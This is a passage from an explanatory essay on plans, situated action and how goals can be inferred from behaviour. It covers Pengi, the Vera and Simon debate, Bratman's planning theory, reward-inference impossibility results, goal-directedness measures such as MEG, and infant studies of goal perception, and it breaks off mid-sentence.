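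They also filmed pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once, because there might be a wall in the way or a monster to shoot on the right first. In one case the player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. Viewers generally agreed that these players had followed the instruction.

So advice can guide behaviour without fixing the next movement. But these cases don't show that plans have little effect. Without Agre's sentence, his three subjects would probably have gone somewhere else, and whoever wrote the sentence had to know the route.

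### A penguin without a plan

*Pengi* describes a program Agre and Chapman built to show how much a system can do without plans. The program plays Pengo, a commercial video game in which the player steers a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it, but blocks slide only in straight lines.

Suppose no block is in line with the bee. The penguin could walk to the left of one block and kick it to the right, so that it stops against a second block, directly above the bee. It could then walk round to the top of the first block and kick it down. A conventional planner would work out all four actions before starting, and its executive would perform the last kick because it was fourth on the list. Pengi chooses each action afresh from what is on the screen. It goes to the first block because it detects an arrangement in which that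 kick would be useful. It makes the final kick because a block beside the penguin is now in line with a bee, and it does not need to represent that kick as part of a larger scheme.

The central part of Pengi is a fixed logic circuit whose output depends only on its present input. A separate visual system finds things by their role in the game. A conventional program might have a symbol for each bee, such as BEE-34, but Pengi registers "the bee I am chasing", which may be a different bee a moment later.

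Agre and Chapman say that Pengi plays a decent game, dropping one routine for another when an opportunity appears and combining routines in useful ways they did not foresee. It also does silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle. They designed the circuit by imagining common situations in the game and what a player should do in each, so they did much of the looking ahead before the program ran. Pengi is like the traveller who carries a card listing which route to take when, though its card is much better than most because one rule about "the bee I am chasing" covers every bee.

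The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected that a system that stores an action for every possible situation needs storage that grows exponentially with the number of facts describing a situation. Chapman reports that Ginsberg extended this objection to Pengi. If a situation consists of 30 facts, each either true or false, a complete table needs $2^{30}$ rows, or about a billion, and 60 facts need about a billion billion. Pengi avoids this growth because its rules ignore most of the facts. Such rules work if the right action depends on only a few facts at a time, which is probably truer of Pengi's game, kicking ice at bees, than of chess. Agre and Chapman suggest that Pengi might need to consult a plan if the game became harder, and they do not claim that plans are useless.

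Rodney Brooks's robots, which Agre groups with Pengi, had separate layers of control. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robot needed no central plan to coordinate them. An observer might say the robot was exploring the room, although no part of it had worked out a route.

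### The reply from Vera and Simon

Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver had helped establish the planning model, thought Suchman and her allies had misdescribed both their own systems and his. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that their opponents' systems still depend on symbols. They define a symbol as any pattern that stands for something else and that a system can compare with other patterns, behaving differently depending on whether they match. A symbol need not be a word, and the system need not be conscious of it.

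Their main example is a driver on a bend. An experienced driver follows the road without thinking about the steering wheel, and defenders of situated action say that she is responding directly to the situation. Vera and Simon answer that her eyes receive only patterns of light. Her brain has to turn these into something that stands for "the road curves to the left". This triggers something that stands for "turn to the left", which then has to become a series of muscle movements. The rule linking the two looks simple because complicated processes handle perception before it and movement after it. They say Brooks's robots are good examples of the same arrangement.

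Vera and Simon also find Suchman's canoe example implausible. Stunt performers often say that 99 per cent of their work is planning, and a canoeist who expected to abandon her route halfway down the rapids would be foolish to set out. Good plans include ways to recover from mistakes. Vera and Simon add that most plans are strategies that determine each action from current information about the situation, rather than fixed lists of actions.

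The strategy described in this last reply is what this report has been calling a policy, and Pengi has one too. If every such rule is a plan, then the traveller who walks to the barrier out of habit is following a plan, and nobody could act skilfully without one. Suchman denied a narrower claim, that people act by carrying out steps they have already specified, and Vera and Simon do not defend that claim. They say that people frequently act without planning, and that pure planning with no feedback from the situation is ineffective.

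William Clancey answered that Vera and Simon, in their account of symbols, had confused the model with the thing it represents. Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, accepts that the word "symbol" can usefully cover words, smoke signals and maps in the brain. But he argues that the representations in a computer model are stored descriptions written by a person, while those in the brain are neither fixed nor written in any language. Even if a program that steers like a driver contains symbols for bends, we therefore can't conclude that the driver's brain stores anything similar. Clancey reasonably warns against inferring a mechanism from a simulation, but Vera and Simon's point about the driver still holds, because something in her brain must distinguish a left-hand bend from a right-hand one.

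Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, treats plans as products of people's activity and resources for it, and denies that they control it. Vera and Simon had taken her to mean that plans have no effect on actions. That claim is hard to believe, and her own example of canoeing through rapids counts against it. If the plan brings the canoe into the rapids on the left, every later paddle stroke differs from what it would have been on the right. "Resource" describes this influence better than "controller", but calling a plan a resource explains little about how it influences action.

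### Plans for people with little time

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more definite account of what a plan does in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, published in the same year as Suchman's book. He argues that planning to do something settles the question of whether to do it, which a strong desire or a prediction of one's own behaviour does not. Someone with a plan will not normally reopen that question without a reason.

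Suppose the traveller decides in the evening to catch the 8.10 train the next day. She has not decided which shoes to wear or which side of the road to walk on, and she may not yet have chosen a route. In Bratman's account, plans are partial in this way, and people fill them in as they go. Even before she leaves the house, her decision gives her a problem of means, which is how to wake up early enough. It also filters out options that conflict with it. When a friend suggests breakfast at eight, she declines because she would miss the train, without weighing the pleasure of breakfast against everything else she might do that day.

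An agent with unlimited time to think could work out the best action again at every moment, using the formula for expected utility given earlier. People can't, and they also need to know roughly what they will do tomorrow so that they and others can make arrangements around it. If thinking again takes $c$ minutes, and there is a probability $q$ that it will reveal an option that saves $g$ minutes, then on average it is worth doing only when

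$$q\,g > c$$

If it takes the traveller three minutes to check for a better route and a better one would save her ten, she should check only when the chance of finding one is above 30 per cent. On an ordinary morning she should go without checking, but she should check if she hears that the council has been digging up the road.

Bratman agrees with Suchman that plans are vague, and he can explain why this is an advantage. The canoeist decides to keep left of the big rock and leaves the strokes to her skill. But Bratman thinks plans partly control behaviour. Her decision rules out the right-hand channel, and by the time she reaches the rock she may no longer be able to change her mind. He also agrees with Vera and Simon that plans help cause behaviour, but he doesn't have to call every rule that guides behaviour a plan.

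His account describes what commitments do and why creatures with limited time would benefit from them. It does not settle what happens in the brain, since several mechanisms could provide such commitments. It also says little about how the traveller recognises the station or gets round a puddle, and Suchman would reasonably say that most of the journey consists of such things. But it identifies a kind of planning that Pengi lacks, which is ruling out an option now because it conflicts with something one intends to do later, as when the traveller turns down breakfast to catch a train.

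### Planning as something people learn from one another

Agre and Chapman suggest that people learn this kind of planning from one another, by using language in shared activities, and that following one's own plan is much like following someone else's directions. They point out that children learn to collaborate before they make plans for themselves.

Another writer on AI takes this idea much further in an essay drafted in 2023 and published in 2026. The writer thinks human long-term planning is a collection of separate habits picked up from the people around us, rather than a general ability that grows out of simple reflexes and then rules of thumb, as many in the field assume. For example, most teenagers who look at universities as they finish school do so because everyone else does, or because it suits the sort of person they want to be, even though it is easy to describe this as planning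 for the future.

The essay discusses someone else's example of a foresighted plan, ordering a Swedish cake a week before eating it. The writer likes cake just as much but has never thought of ordering food so far ahead, and thinks this is because he or she never learned the habit. It is also hard to see how anyone could discover the habit by trial and error, because the reward comes a week after the action. In machine learning, working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later result is called temporal credit assignment. The writer suspects that individual brains don't solve this problem over such long periods. Cultures do something similar instead, because people whose behaviour happened to serve long-term goals were more successful and others copied them. After thousands of years of this, the available habits look as though they came from a planner. The role of company founder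 is an advanced example, since anyone who adopts it also learns to work hard, ask for help and tell a story about pursuing a goal.

If this is right, agency may have no simple core, even if people have a general ability to learn. The writer imagines an animal as clever as a human but less interested in approval. It would become very good at getting around its immediate surroundings and meeting its needs, but would never develop long-term planning.

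The evidence for this is mostly introspection, and people are often wrong about why they do things. The cake example also seems to support the case less than the writer supposes. People who have been told that ordering a cake brings one next week have learned a consequence of an action. If they use that knowledge to decide whether to order, they are planning in the narrow sense, with a world model they got from other people. Being told also avoids the problem of credit assignment, because they don't have to wait a week to find out what ordering does.

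Even if people learn most long-term planning in this way, there may still be a smaller general core. The writer allows for one, granting that people have very general ways of dealing with their immediate physical and social surroundings, and that some people do reason backwards from distant goals. A core would also help explain how people combine habits they learned separately. A traveller may have learned from her parents to check the timetable and from a colleague to take the bus when it snows. On the first morning when both routes to the station are closed, she has to see that combining these habits will get her to the train. She could be copying someone who did the same, but people meet too many new combinations for copying to explain every case.

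## Can a goal be read off behaviour?

Anyone who watches the traveller for a few weeks will say that she wants to catch her train. But an observer needs some way to tell a goal she has from one that merely fits what she did, whether that goal is something inside her, a pattern in her walk or partly a matter of how someone chooses to describe her. This is difficult because any behaviour fits at least one goal.

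### Why some goal always fits

Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that the traveller takes in situation $s$. Now invent a reward function, a rule that gives each action a score:

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an observer gives a person full marks for whatever she actually does and fewer for anything else. By that scoring, she is maximising her total reward. But this "goal" only restates her behaviour, and the observer has to know everything she does before writing it down.

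A reward of zero for everything also fits, since no other behaviour would have earned more. Abel and colleagues trace this result to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell. Both are early work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates what someone wants from what they do.

An observer could rule out the zero reward, which predicts nothing, by requiring a real goal to make the observed behaviour the only best choice, but $R_\pi$ would still pass. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove more generally that some combination of beliefs and a goal singles out a system's behaviour exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the system never chooses at random. For any deterministic system, one such combination includes the belief that it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly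 what it does. They suspect that nobody would learn much about a real agent by attributing such a belief to it.

### Three travellers on one road

Simplicity is a reason to prefer "She wants to get to the station", which is short, to $R_\pi$, which amounts to a long list. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough once we allow that people make mistakes.

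They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her cleverness and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)=\pi$, and has to work out $p$ and $R$ from it. Similarly, someone told only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

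Here are three travellers who use the two routes from the earlier example.

| Traveller | What she wants | How she chooses | Both routes open | Short route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | To reach the station as soon as possible | Picks the best option for her goal | Short route | Long route |
| Anti-rational planner | To stay away from the station as long as possible | Picks the worst option for her goal | Short route | Long route |
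| Fixed routine | Nothing | Does what her card lists for each situation | Short route | Long route |

The second traveller prefers a 30-minute walk to a 20-minute one, but she gets every decision exactly wrong. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. Closing the road identified the creature of habit, but it does not distinguish these three. Closing more roads would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

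They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. To turn the rational traveller into the anti-rational one, a programmer only has to add two minus signs. To get the fixed routine, the programmer takes any description of a planner and a reward, works out the resulting policy, and declares that the traveller would follow it whatever she wanted. In symbols, with $K$ for the length of the shortest program and $p_\pi$ for the planner that always produces $\pi$,

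$$K(p_\pi, 0)\;\leq\; K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is small. The routine with no goal is therefore about as simple as any description of her can be.

The true description may well be longer, because it has to specify her biases. For example, experimenters have found that people offer different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give several such reasons to think the true description is complicated, but they call this a conjecture. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true description is a single digit.

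The fixed routine seems to me the less worrying of the two rivals. If the shortest way to write her card is to run a planner on the goal of reaching the station, it is odd to say that the routine leaves the goal out. The minus signs are a harder problem, because both descriptions contain a goal and the goals are different.

This disagreement doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but it matters to a friend who offers her a lift to the station. She accepts in all three cases, but the first traveller is grateful, the second gets what she least wants, and the third doesn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Using an earlier theorem, they show that however such a system acts, some reward function fits everything the person does and puts the system short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

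People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and cannot have learned all of these from observation. Dennett would accept something similar, since he thinks nobody can attribute beliefs to a person without assuming that she is largely rational. He can therefore exclude the anti-rational traveller from the start, but only because of how he defines the intentional stance, not because of anything she does.

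### Comparing agents with devices

Another approach is to accept that anything can be described as an agent, and to ask whether that description does better than its rivals. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two families of hypotheses. A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve some goal. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. If the two families start out equally probable, Bayes's rule gives

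$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the goals that an agent might have, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over the rules that a device might follow.

The test used a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons but made mistakes at an unknown rate. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a higher probability, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7.

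| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
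| Makes the same moves, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The straight run makes an agent more than 900 times as probable as a device. The third row shows that a system can wander and still appear to have a goal, if a device would have been unlikely to reach the same place at all.

But the last two rows describe identical moves. The classification reverses because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. The random triangle is classed as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, only because the comparison has no option besides agent and device. Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether anyone could in principle separate agents from other systems in this way, given that every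 deterministic system is the best possible agent for some goal. The maze avoids this problem because it has only four possible goals. An observer who allowed every conceivable goal would have to decide how low a probability to give the far-fetched ones.

The comparison also reveals little about planning. Orseau and colleagues point out that part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. That difference in length makes it a good candidate for an agent in their sense, though it does not plan in the narrow sense.

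### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison uses only what a system actually does. In their example, a rock in a pipe blocks the water perfectly, so its behaviour might suggest a goal. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that attributing a goal to it could not shorten it. They would ask instead whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

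Suppose the council diverts the short route so that it ends at the library. If the traveller hears of this and takes the long route, the observer learns something he could not have learned from months of ordinary mornings. This test works only if the traveller knows about the diversion. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change that a system can learn about before settling on a policy from one that happens afterwards without warning. In their example of a mouse on ice, the experimenter would make the first kind of change by moving the cheese in every trial until the mouse had adjusted, and the second by moving it once, after the mouse had settled on a policy.

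Kenton and colleagues do not count an AI program that stops learning after training as an agent, because it usually won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They count the whole training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different program if those effects had been different then. By this standard, a chess program could beat everyone in the world without being an agent, which is far from how most people use the word.

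MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, find a deeper difficulty with the test, which separates ordinary events from the mechanisms that link them but does not say how to decide which are which. When the traveller hears about the diversion, an observer could say that the mechanism of the route has changed and that she has adopted a new policy in response. An equally careful observer could treat the news as one more input to an old policy, which always included the rule "if the short route is diverted, take the long one". She passes the test on the first account and may fail it on the second, although her behaviour is the same in both.

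### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott and colleagues therefore drop the yes-or-no test and measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. They first need to know what someone with a given utility function $U$ would do. They do not assume perfect competence. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as it can, because any further regularity would be an assumption that the goal does not justify. For a single decision, these policies have the form

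$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\bigr)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\bigr)}$$

where $d$ is an option and $s$ is what the system observes. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes more and more certain. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

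Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $|D|$ is the number of options in each, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the decision is made, and $\pi^{*}$ runs over the policies just described. The formula compares the best prediction that uses the goal with a random guess among the options.

Suppose roadworks determine which of the traveller's two routes is quicker each morning. Each is quicker half the time, and a notice outside her door tells her which. She takes the quicker one on 90 per cent of mornings. The best model gives the quicker route a probability of 0.9, so the average logarithm of its predictions is $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1$, or about −0.33. A blind guess scores $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. The goal therefore improves the prediction by about 0.37 nats per choice (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). If she took the quicker route every time, the improvement would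 reach its maximum of about 0.69 nats.

Someone who walked the same way every morning out of habit would score zero, because that route would be the quicker one only half the time. If the roadworks never moved and the habitual route was always quicker, the same habit would score 0.69. The score therefore depends on which situations happen to arise. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings.

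An anti-rational traveller who took the slower route on 90 per cent of mornings would also score 0.37 for the goal of arriving quickly, because the goal predicts her choices equally well once $\beta$ is negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance. This matches how people talk, but it assumes that a person with a goal does better at it than chance, and the anti-rational traveller does worse.

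They tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, where wind sometimes pushed an agent towards a cliff along the top. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when a single square counted as the goal, but 18.9 when four squares did, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. A program also searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy. For the four-square goal, it found one that scored 35.4, nearly twice the score of the reward for which the policy was actually optimal. The policy always went to the nearest of the four squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better, and an observer who trusted the highest score would have attributed the wrong goal.

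An observer also has to choose which outcomes the goal may concern. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, $R_\pi$ is allowed again, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

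The formula allows only for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. If a traveller misreads the same sign every day, the formula gives her a lower score for wanting to reach the station, even though she wants to reach it as much as anyone. A 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, designed for language models, addresses part of this problem. They first test what a system can do, then work out how well it could perform with those abilities, and measure how far its actual performance falls short. This separates not wanting something from not being able to get it, provided that the system tried during the first test.

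### This cheese, any cheese or something yellow

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this sort can be objective. Some of their examples are less damaging than they suggest. In one, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese, so every path is equally good. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero when nothing the mouse does affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviour is then equally directed at the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and the mouse's behaviour in a maze with no cheese seems to provide no evidence.

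Their stronger objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow. It may want to end its hunger or to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. These goals all predict the same run, so they get the same score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose the traveller's choice of route affects whether she gets to work only through whether she is on the platform at 8.10. Then she is at least as goal-directed towards standing on the platform as towards getting to work, although she probably wants to be on the platform only to get to work. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting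 for the final result, but cannot use the score to tell ends from means.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these measures treat a system as the only agent in its world. If two mice race for the same cheese and can watch each other, a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse has to guess which, and the first mouse may have counted on that guess. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

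Looking inside a system may not easily reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The experiment was narrow, though, because it used simple networks and artificial tasks. They also admit that their programs may not have suited the job, although linear and non-linear versions gave the same result.

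They would rather watch systems in realistic simulations and record things such as how persistently each one acts, without first deciding what its goal is. This may be a better way to find out whether an AI system is dangerous. But a simulation only produces more behaviour, and anyone who then asks what the system's goal was will still have to make the same choice between descriptions.

### When beliefs can vary too

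So far the observer has judged what serves a goal by how the world really is. But someone walking away from the station may want to reach it and be wrong about where it is. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by attributing beliefs and a goal together. They pair an environment the system might believe it is in with a goal, which is to make some event as likely as possible to happen at least once. They then ask which pairs make the observed behaviour optimal.

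Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and most have many. The interpretations can differ by much more than a change of scale, which supports Dennett against Davidson on the case of Ella.

They also prove that if a system can be interpreted as having certain beliefs and a goal now, an updated version of that interpretation will fit it after its next action and observation. The update follows Bayes's rule, but, oddly, the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded, even if it has.

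Suppose the traveller wants to get a message to a friend. At lunchtime she leaves it at the friend's office. There is a 90 per cent chance that the friend was there to receive it and will stay there all afternoon. Otherwise the friend is at home. If the traveller has time for one more visit, she should go to the friend's home, because if the friend is at the office, the message has already been delivered. An observer could conclude that she believes her friend is at home, or that she thinks the friend is probably at the office but doesn't care about delivering the message twice. Her movements fit both interpretations, so the observer cannot infer her beliefs without first establishing what she wants. McGregor and colleagues show that an interpretation of the second kind, with ordinary Bayesian beliefs and a goal that counts only the first success, is always available.

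The consistency result can fail for systems with limited memory. In the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off and never leaves if he always drives on, so his best policy is to turn off at random. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this puzzle, no interpretation of the driver updates in the way just described.

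They present the large number of interpretations as a strength of their approach, because it reflects Dennett's idea that an observer chooses to take the intentional stance. But they admit they have no way to judge which interpretation is better or more natural, and in Dennett's view that judgement was supposed to exclude the lectern. They suspect the answer involves limited resources. A real brain could hardly store most of the bizarre beliefs that the mathematics permits, so an observer who knew its limits could discard many of them.

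*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a related test for whether a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. A system passes if its internal states change as an agent's beliefs about the problem should, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This excludes some interpretations that outward behaviour alone would allow, but the observer still has to propose the problem.

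### What experiments can settle

How much an experiment can reveal depends on what the observer already assumes about the system. Suppose the short route to the station also passes a bakery. If the traveller is perfectly rational and knows her surroundings, an experimenter can find out whether she cares about the bakery or the shorter walk by moving the bakery to the long route. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh shows that an observer who watched an optimal agent in every possible arrangement of its world could work out its whole reward function, except for its scale and starting point, which don't affect any choice. In the same way, a few trials with yellow soap would reveal a good deal about the mouse.

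If the traveller may instead be following a card, each experiment rules out the cards that lack the relevant line. Suppose an experimenter changes the roads 20 times, and each time only one of two routes leads to the station. A card written without the station in mind would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Experiments can therefore make coincidence a very poor explanation, but they cannot rule out a card that somebody wrote with the station in mind. There is still a goal in that case, but it belongs to whoever wrote the card, much as Kenton and colleagues say of the thermostat and its designers.

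None of these experiments can rule out the anti-rational traveller. However the experimenter rearranges the roads, she works out which route would keep her away from the station longest and then takes the other. An observer can rule her out only by assuming, before the first experiment, that people tend to do what serves their goals.

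## Are goals and agents concepts that human minds impose?

The assumption that people tend to act in ways that serve their goals may be built into human minds. Psychologists have found signs of it in adults watching cardboard triangles and in infants under a year old. If it is built in, people might see goals whether or not there are any, and their agreement about what the traveller wants would be poor evidence that she wants anything.

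### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes, made by shifting cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked the women only to write down what happened. One gave an almost entirely geometrical description, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, birds in two cases and people in most of the rest, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

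The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions. The questions encouraged this, since viewers had to say what kind of person the big triangle was. But their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioner, and in another, a husband and wife argue over their child. So these viewers still saw people when the film ran in an order nobody had designed, but they no longer agreed on what those people wanted.

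*Agent tracking*, an account of how people identify agents, points out that viewers interpret such movements as agency even when they don't think a real agent is present. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated to follow. By Dennett's standard, then, the chase is a real pattern in the film. The people who moved the triangle wanted it to look like a pursuer, so a viewer who says it is chasing the disc can guess where it will go next, despite mistaking the triangle for an agent.

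How much intention adults see in a moving figure depends on both its shape and how it moves. Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, showed triangles to 46 people and stick figures to another 38. People attributed more intention to the triangles when the figures moved as if each had thoughts about the other, but more to the stick figures when the movement was random. A human outline can apparently make up for some of the purpose that the movement lacks.

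### What infants expect

The students in 1944 had grown up with stories and probably cartoons. Infants have seen less, but they cannot say what they think, so researchers measure how long an infant looks at something and usually take a longer look as a sign that the infant did not expect it.

Many later studies are modelled on Amanda Woodward's 1998 paper, *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand either followed a new path to the same toy or followed the old path to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when it reached for the other toy, so they had apparently registered what the person was reaching for more than how her arm moved. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object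 about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds did not show it when an object with mechanical digits grasped the toy. In later work, even a metallic glove on a human hand removed the effect in young infants.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues used animated shapes instead. In their 1995 study, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight across, although they had already seen the jump many times. In further studies, infants aged six to 12 months could work out any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance. It needs only the idea that actions reach goals efficiently in given surroundings, and leaves out beliefs and desires.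 Liu (2021) observes that it is still an open question whether infants combine what people want, see and make happen into one coherent theory.

Several later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took a harder way to its goal and 8.1 seconds when it took an easier one. The nine-month-olds in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* saw an agent go round a wall to reach an object, and expected it to keep pursuing that object after a second one appeared. The researchers predicted that a control group, shown the same curved path with no wall, would form no such expectation because the detour served no purpose.

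Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can also tell how much an agent wants something. In one of their films, described in MIT's *How badly do you want something*, a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. After seeing an agent reach two goals equally often but with more effort for one, the infants expected the agent to prefer that one. The result held whether the experimenters varied the height, width or steepness of what the agent had to cross, so the infants were probably responding to effort in general and not to one visual feature.

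### Which of these findings have held up

Studies of infants have usually been small, and some well-known results have not been replicated in larger studies. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. The consortium's first project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The next three gave null results or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In one, 37 laboratories used a method that had previously shown infants preferring a helpful character to an unhelpful one, but they did not find that preference.

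That failure concerns whether infants like helpers, which goes beyond seeing that someone has a goal. McMillan and colleagues report no test on this scale of the studies by Woodward, Gergely and Csibra, or Liu. Researchers have found Woodward's result in several variations of the experiment, but the exact ages and the size of the effect are not settled. McMillan and colleagues also warn that infants may look longer because of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and this uncertainty affects every looking-time experiment described above.

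Findings about beliefs are less reliable. A 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues suggested that two-year-olds look towards the place where someone with a false belief is about to act. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 children, and two of the original researchers took part in the work. Only about half the children looked towards the place where the person was about to act, so the method could not test whether they understood false beliefs. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* used a different method and had a more encouraging result. Infants preferred whichever rabbit opened the box where the rabbits would have expected a wanted toy to be, but the preferences were only 58 and 57 per cent, where 50 is chance.

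Infants are also slow to use goals to predict what will happen next. In *Action Prediction Allows Hypothesis Testing via Internal Forward Models*, 53 per cent of the six-month-olds who gave usable data looked ahead to the goal of an eating action, against 84 per cent at ten months. Infants' scores at six months were unrelated to their scores at ten months. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, found that 40 infants aged 15 months used a hand's goal to predict where it would go next if the hand had grasped a toy, but not if the back of the hand had brushed the toy. On this evidence, infants seem likely to be sensitive to goals early on, but not to have a full theory of other minds in their first year.

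### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a mathematical account of what an observer does. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. The observer sees the actions and works backwards, asking which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to choose them. By Bayes's rule,

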